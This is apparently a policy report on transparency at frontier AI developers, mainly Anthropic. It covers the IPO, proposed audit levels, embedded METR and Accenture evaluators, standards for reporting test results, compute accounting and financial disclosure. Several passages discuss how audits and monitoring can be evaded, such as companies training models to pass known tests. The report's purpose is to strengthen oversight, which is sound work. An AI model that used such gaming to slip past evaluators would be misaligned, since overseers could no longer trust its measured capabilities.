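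The statement does not specify what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy its signatories, whereas the owner of a restaurant with a C hygiene grade knows to clean the kitchen. Protesters outside the company's headquarters on listing day made a more specific demand, a ban on AI that improves itself. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was trying to get AI developers to compete on safety.

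Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). We cannot tell from the price whether investors had heard the warnings and ignored them.

The company and its banks chose the $83 offering price, and banks usually price an offering low enough for the shares to rise. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks American IPOs, puts the average first-day gain since 1980 at about 19%, measured at the close. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first close of just over $97, so Anthropic's first-day gain was about average.

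A share price also reacts mainly to news, and the statement contained very little. Investors had known about the February change for nine months and could have read the risk factors for three weeks. Even if worries about safety did lower the share price, nobody could tell from the jump. If those worries took 5% off the opening price, the shares would otherwise have opened at about $117, or 41% above the offer price, but that price can't be observed.

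The following days show that a single price move proves little about whether investors care about safety. The shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November amid a wider fall in technology stocks (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By 3 December they were back near $120 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). If the first jump proved that investors were indifferent to safety, the same reasoning would imply that they started to care five days later and had stopped again by December.

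Investors could also have believed every warning and still bought, because a share price reflects the losses a disaster would cause the company, which may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. A better test would compare how Anthropic's shares and those of similar companies moved after news of an unexpected safety failure at Anthropic on an otherwise quiet trading day. This test was impossible before the company listed.

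### Changes that followed disclosure

Companies and legislators have changed course after disclosures several times. The difficulty is to show that the disclosure was the cause.

| What changed | What outsiders had learned | Time between them | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped exit agreements that barred criticism (2024) | Journalists published the terms | Days | Few |
| Anthropic backed away from similar clauses (2024) | The reports about OpenAI | About two months | Objections from its own former staff |
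| OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT (2025) | The Raine family's lawsuit quoted their son's chats | About five weeks | Pressure from regulators and legislators; work already under way |
| Anthropic searched its records for break-ins (2026) | OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face | Two days | Few |
| California and New York required safety frameworks (2025) | Developers had published their own since 2023 | About two years | International summits; lobbying by safety groups |

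The exit agreements are the clearest case of disclosure changing what a company does. OpenAI had used them for years, and nothing else seems to have changed in the week it dropped them. The people most affected were its own staff, who understood the terms immediately and could take their skills to a rival. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post that reports a critic's claims, says the company backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. Neither change cost the company involved much money.

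The parental controls are harder to credit to disclosure alone. OpenAI announced them a week after the family sued, so engineers had probably begun the work earlier. The lawsuit may have brought the launch forward, but it carried a threat of damages as well as publicity.

Anthropic credits its own policy with a much larger effect. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that these helped to shape the laws in California and New York and the EU's code. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. But the British government had asked developers to publish safety policies before its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May. Some would probably have done so without Anthropic's example. The voluntary frameworks made the laws easier to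 write, because legislators could require something companies already produced, but it is less clear that they are the reason the laws exist.

A list of successes like this one is also biased. It leaves out disclosures that seem to have changed nothing, such as those behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It also misses problems that companies fixed before publication to avoid embarrassment, which outsiders rarely hear about.

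### Can public pressure work without legal force?

Public pressure takes few resources and can work very quickly. A single university team can grade a whole industry. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements within days, while Musk's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a verdict on whether it was filed in time. Pressure can also shape legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in Congress.

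The argument that disclosure doesn't change what companies do is that nobody outside them has both the knowledge and the power to act. METR has read OpenAI's transcripts but cannot order a change. Anthropic's public shareholders own a large amount of stock but cannot outvote the founders. Customers can leave but know little. Employees often know the most, and some act on it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and spoke at the protest two months later. Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 other employees, and the company went ahead with its listing.

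Anthropic's explanation for the February change also supports the sceptics. The company had made a public promise partly to put pressure on itself and its rivals, then decided that competition made it too hard to keep.

The two sides could agree on most of the cases in the table, because the companies gave up little in any of them. They disagree about whether pressure can make a developer do something costly, such as delay a profitable model, when no law, lawsuit or contract requires it. The best candidate for such a case so far is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company says its public policy drove the work on those safeguards. But it also describes their cost as reasonable, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have built them without the policy.

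Researchers could copy the mine-safety study by comparing developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws with those just below it, before and after the laws took effect. If delayed releases or outside tests increased more among the larger developers, the legal duties would explain part of the change. If both groups changed equally, publicity would be a better explanation. However, so few developers are near the threshold that one company's decision could change the result. Emails about why a company postponed a release would be much better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them unless somebody sues.

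## Proposed standards for disclosing capabilities and finances

An auditor could read such emails without a lawsuit if the company agreed or a law required it. California and New York do not require audits of AI developers' safety practices. The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluations, but this applies only to companies that sign it and can find a qualified evaluator.

### Four levels of audit

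*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, so that companies do not assess themselves. Publishing all the information would not solve the problem, because some details would help attackers or competitors, and most readers could not interpret the rest. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

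The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it would miss | Rough cost | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
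| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more | During 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; every model and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
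| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all developers near the leading edge adopt AAL-1 and that the most advanced adopt AAL-2 soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment from early 2026. Even several million dollars a year is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, though not for a start-up. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of evaluation, which is a harder limit than money.

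They also warn that an accurate audit of a model can still give a wrong picture of the company. A public chatbot may pass every test while one customer uses a version with fewer safeguards. Or a well-guarded chatbot may run on servers so poorly secured that a thief can copy the model and run it without any safeguards. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

Audits remain voluntary unless customers, insurers or legislators require them. The FRONTIER Act would make them compulsory. Anthropic drafted a variation on that bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered Anthropic's version stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

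### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer says it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. An AAL-2 audit of that claim might go as follows.

The auditor and the company first sign a contract that sets which risks and models the audit covers, what level of assurance it provides and what counts as a pass. If the contract covers only the public chatbot, the company can pass without anyone looking at its internal models. The auditor therefore needs the freedom to widen the scope, and has to report anything left out and why.

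The company then gives the auditor access to its models with their safeguards switched off, samples of training and testing logs, and the records of release decisions. To prevent leaks, the auditor may have to work in the company's offices or on a monitored laptop. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, or it could train its next model to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

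Next, the auditor gathers evidence. Suppose the company has 40 models. The auditor picks some at random, compares the date of each test with the date staff first used the model, and repeats a few of the tests. If the company skipped the test for four of the 40 models, a sample of eight would miss all four 39% of the time, while a sample of 20 would miss them 5% of the time.

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits, drew heavily on documents and answers from Anthropic. At AAL-2, an auditor would still use such material but base its conclusions mainly on evidence it had checked directly.

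The auditor then writes an opinion that states the level of assurance, the conclusion, the reasoning and any reservations. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record includes the company's objections. An opinion is worth little if it can only be favourable, and METR has shown that a reviewer can disagree with a company. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

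The board and sometimes a regulator receive the full audit report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator can settle disputes over redactions. The auditor's opinion should lapse if the company makes an important change to the models or safeguards it covers.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff, check that the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. An auditor who arrived after a model's release would have to reconstruct much of this from records.

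The arrangement addresses monitoring, which Gadinis (2026) considers Anthropic's greatest weakness, though he thinks the company is good at writing rules and explaining its decisions. Anthropic admits in its S-1 that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Gadinis notes that insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew about the problems well before outsiders did.

According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 keeps the commitment to embedded evaluators. Investors could sue if the prospectus described evaluators who did not exist, but probably not just because Anthropic ended the arrangement a year later, since the description would have been true when they bought their shares.

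On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know how much they are taking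 on trust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The criticism of METR's authority is the most serious, because more staff would not stop Anthropic from dismissing METR, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisors.

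Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that is also providing evaluators, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That is about $200 million a year each, far more than Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the most demanding audit, though the spending covers much more than one engagement. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

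### Minimum rules for test results

Most developers publish test scores, but Wan and colleagues found that few give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and others founded in December 2025, has written a first standard called AEF-1. Evaluators who follow it cannot accept pay that depends on the result, and they disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they had, their conflicts of interest and any limits on what they could publish.

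AEF-1 is for outside evaluators, but most published scores come from developers. A minimum rule for developers could require them to disclose the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and any overlap between the test and the training data. This would take little extra work, because a competent laboratory already records most of this information.

Such a rule would not stop a company from running 20 tests and publishing only the best result. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which scientists use to prevent this. The company lists its tests and what would count as success before it sees any results, so anyone can later compare the list with the published report. For tests too dangerous to describe in public, the company could give the list to an evaluator instead.

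Companies may still train their models to do well on whatever tests the rule covers. One partial defence is to plant a distinctive string of text in a private test. If a later model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained it on the test.

### Internal use of unreleased models

California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from AI companies' internal use of their models, and New York soon will, but the companies write these summaries themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also check internal use, partly through "compute accounting", which means tracing what a company did with its computing power.

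A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ calculations in a year. If the company can account for 92% of them, the other 8% is about 10²⁶ calculations, enough to train a model that reaches the threshold in the California and New York laws. With a million chips, a gap of 0.8% would be enough.

Compute accounting is technically difficult, and an auditor doing a cheaper audit would probably have to take the company's figures on trust. It would still help to have a simpler rule under which a company publishes the date its staff first used each new model, roughly how many people or agents used it, and whether the model could reach the internet. None of this would reveal how to build the model, though competitors would learn how far ahead the company was.

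### Three financial disclosures

US accounting rules do not define run-rate revenue, so two companies can publish very different figures from identical sales. Suppose sales are $100 million in April, $130 million in May and $169 million in June. Multiplying the quarter's sales by four gives a run rate of about $1.6 billion, while multiplying June's by 12 gives just over $2 billion.

The SEC has asked listed companies since 2020 to define the metrics they publish and explain any change of method. In late 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, asked for comments on whether it should standardise some financial performance measures. A common definition would make companies comparable but might suit some businesses badly. Requiring each company to publish its formula and the actual sales used in it would be nearly as useful and much easier to agree on.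 SEC staff could check this information at a listed company, but OpenAI's disclosure would be voluntary until it lists.

A standard for disclosing commitments to buy computing power could build on an old SEC rule. Until 2020, most listed companies had to publish a table of their contractual obligations, sorted by when payment was due. The SEC dropped the requirement that year and considered the table largely a repeat of information elsewhere in the filings. The table looks more useful now that conflicting totals have been reported for Anthropic's commitments. AI companies already have to collect the figures for a new version, which should also separate cloud purchases from leases that have not started and show how much the company could cancel.

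Deals in which a supplier also invests are harder to see. For example, a chip company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion on the company's chips. The chip company reports $8 billion of sales, and the developer reports a successful funding round. Both reports are accurate, but much of the money the chip company invested has come back to it as sales.

Disclosure rules on related parties depend partly on voting power, so they might miss some of these deals. The SEC's rule, for example, covers shareholders with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic has Class N shares, which generally carry no votes and belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A partner that held only these could own a large stake without being covered by the 5% test, although Anthropic might have to disclose the deals for other reasons. A better rule would require a company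 to disclose, for each large supplier or customer that owns any type of its shares, how much that shareholder invested and how much each paid the other. Auditors could check the payments against contracts and bank records.

### The SEC's answer to its own advisers

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, made a broader proposal in December 2025. It wanted companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how, if at all, their boards oversee it, and report separately on how they use it and any material effects. The committee had found companies' disclosures too inconsistent to compare. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

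The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea at the same meeting. He argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose AI's material effects, and that the agency should resist writing new ones for every "new thing". Commissioner Hester Peirce saw no reason to force uniform disclosure on companies that use AI differently. She also feared that asking about board oversight would push companies into creating "a superfluous AI oversight function", according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). Atkins repeated his view in a 2026 speech, adding that too much information can "obscure" more than it illuminates (quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*). The SEC does not appear to have issued the guidance.

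Atkins has a point that disclosures are too long, and Anthropic's risk factors are an example. But the committee complained that disclosures are not comparable, and a materiality standard does not fix that.

The proposal would have had little effect on leading developers. It focused on companies that use AI and would have let each choose its own definition of AI. It might have helped with a company like Presto, which would have had to explain how its "AI" took orders. It would not have required companies to disclose test results, run-rate formulas or details of computing contracts. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, supported the recommendations but criticized them for not expressly calling for disclosure of the risks of using AI or the effects of other companies' AI.

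### Is financial auditing a good model?

Financial auditors show that outsiders can examine a company's secrets without leaking them. But auditors have had more than a century to work out their methods, and they have legal support that AI evaluators lack.

| | Auditing a listed company's accounts | Auditing AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check against? | Detailed accounting rules | Mostly the company's own policies and a few general laws |
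| Who can do it? | Licensed accountants at registered firms | Anyone the company lets in |
| What if the auditor is careless? | Investors can sue, and a regulator can fine or ban the firm | Mainly a damaged reputation |
| How long is the opinion useful? | It covers a fixed period in the past | Perhaps only until the next update |

The most important difference between financial and AI audits is that an accountant can usually say whether a company recorded a sale correctly, while there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. An AI auditor can say much more firmly whether the company ran the tests it promised. Financial auditing is therefore a good template for checking what a company did, but a poor one for certifying that its model is safe. Even in finance, the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

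Liability is also a problem. An evaluator with 30 employees could not pay for the damage from a disaster, and it might avoid the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for careful, honest auditors, but they warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

Enron illustrates the problem with letting companies pay their auditors. The energy company collapsed in December 2001 after it admitted overstating its profits and outsiders learned how much debt it had kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. An auditor who objected to the accounts risked losing both fees, and might be challenging something Andersen's own consultants had helped design.

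A common safeguard bars an audit firm from earning more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. Enron's fees would not have exceeded that limit, because they made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but the account mattered far more to the Houston office that handled it.

Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, although they note that the board's inspectors still find auditors treating checks as a formality. Companies still pay for their own audits.

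Accenture's position at Anthropic is similar in some ways. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large customers, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. An evaluator whose colleagues sell Claude has a reason to go easy on it. Accenture may not do so, but Congress tried to remove this kind of conflict from auditing after Enron. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

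Audits need not be expensive to fund. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million, enough for some 30 audits at $1 million each. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk.

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't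 show how much changing the payment mattered on its own. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

### Two claims rewritten

Both claims below are invented, but they resemble real announcements. The first is about capability:

> Our new model matches expert programmers on real-world software tasks.

An outsider cannot test this without knowing which experts, which tasks and what "matches" means. A testable version would be longer:

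> Version 2.1 solved 312 of 500 software tasks (62%), with one attempt at each, a four-hour limit and no internet access. Forty engineers with at least five years' experience made 1,000 attempts at the same tasks, with the same tools and time limit, and succeeded in 610 (61%). An outside evaluator wrote the tasks after we finished training, ran the tests and scored all the answers. We paid it a fixed fee. We registered this test in advance and have published the results of every other test we registered. The evaluator will release 100 of the tasks, chosen at random, on 1 June, and version 2.1 will stay available until December.

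In June, anyone with an account could run the 100 tasks under the same conditions. The model should solve about 62, give or take ten. If it solved only 45, the shortfall would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would have to explain it. Readers could also see some of the tasks and argue about whether they resemble real work.

The second claim is about money:

> Our annualised revenue has reached $12 billion.

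The rewritten version uses the same kind of formula that Anthropic reportedly uses:

> In the 28 days to 30 June we earned $840 million from usage, and subscriptions now bring in $90 million a month. Our run rate is 13 × $840 million plus 12 × $90 million, or $12 billion. All figures follow US accounting rules and exclude the share that cloud platforms keep. The usage figure includes one $40 million order that we do not expect to recur, and $60 million from companies that own our shares. On 31 March the same formula gave $10.4 billion. Revenue between those dates was $2.8 billion.

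A reader can subtract the single order, which lowers the run rate to $11.48 billion. The headline was true only because the company assumed that a one-off customer would order 12 more times. The reader can also check whether the figures are consistent. If sales rose steadily, revenue for the quarter should fall between $2.6 billion and $3 billion, and it does.

None of this proves that the sales were real. If the company is listed, its next quarterly report will show whether the $2.8 billion matches its accounts. A private company could hire an accounting firm to compare these few figures with its billing records, which would cost far less than a full audit.
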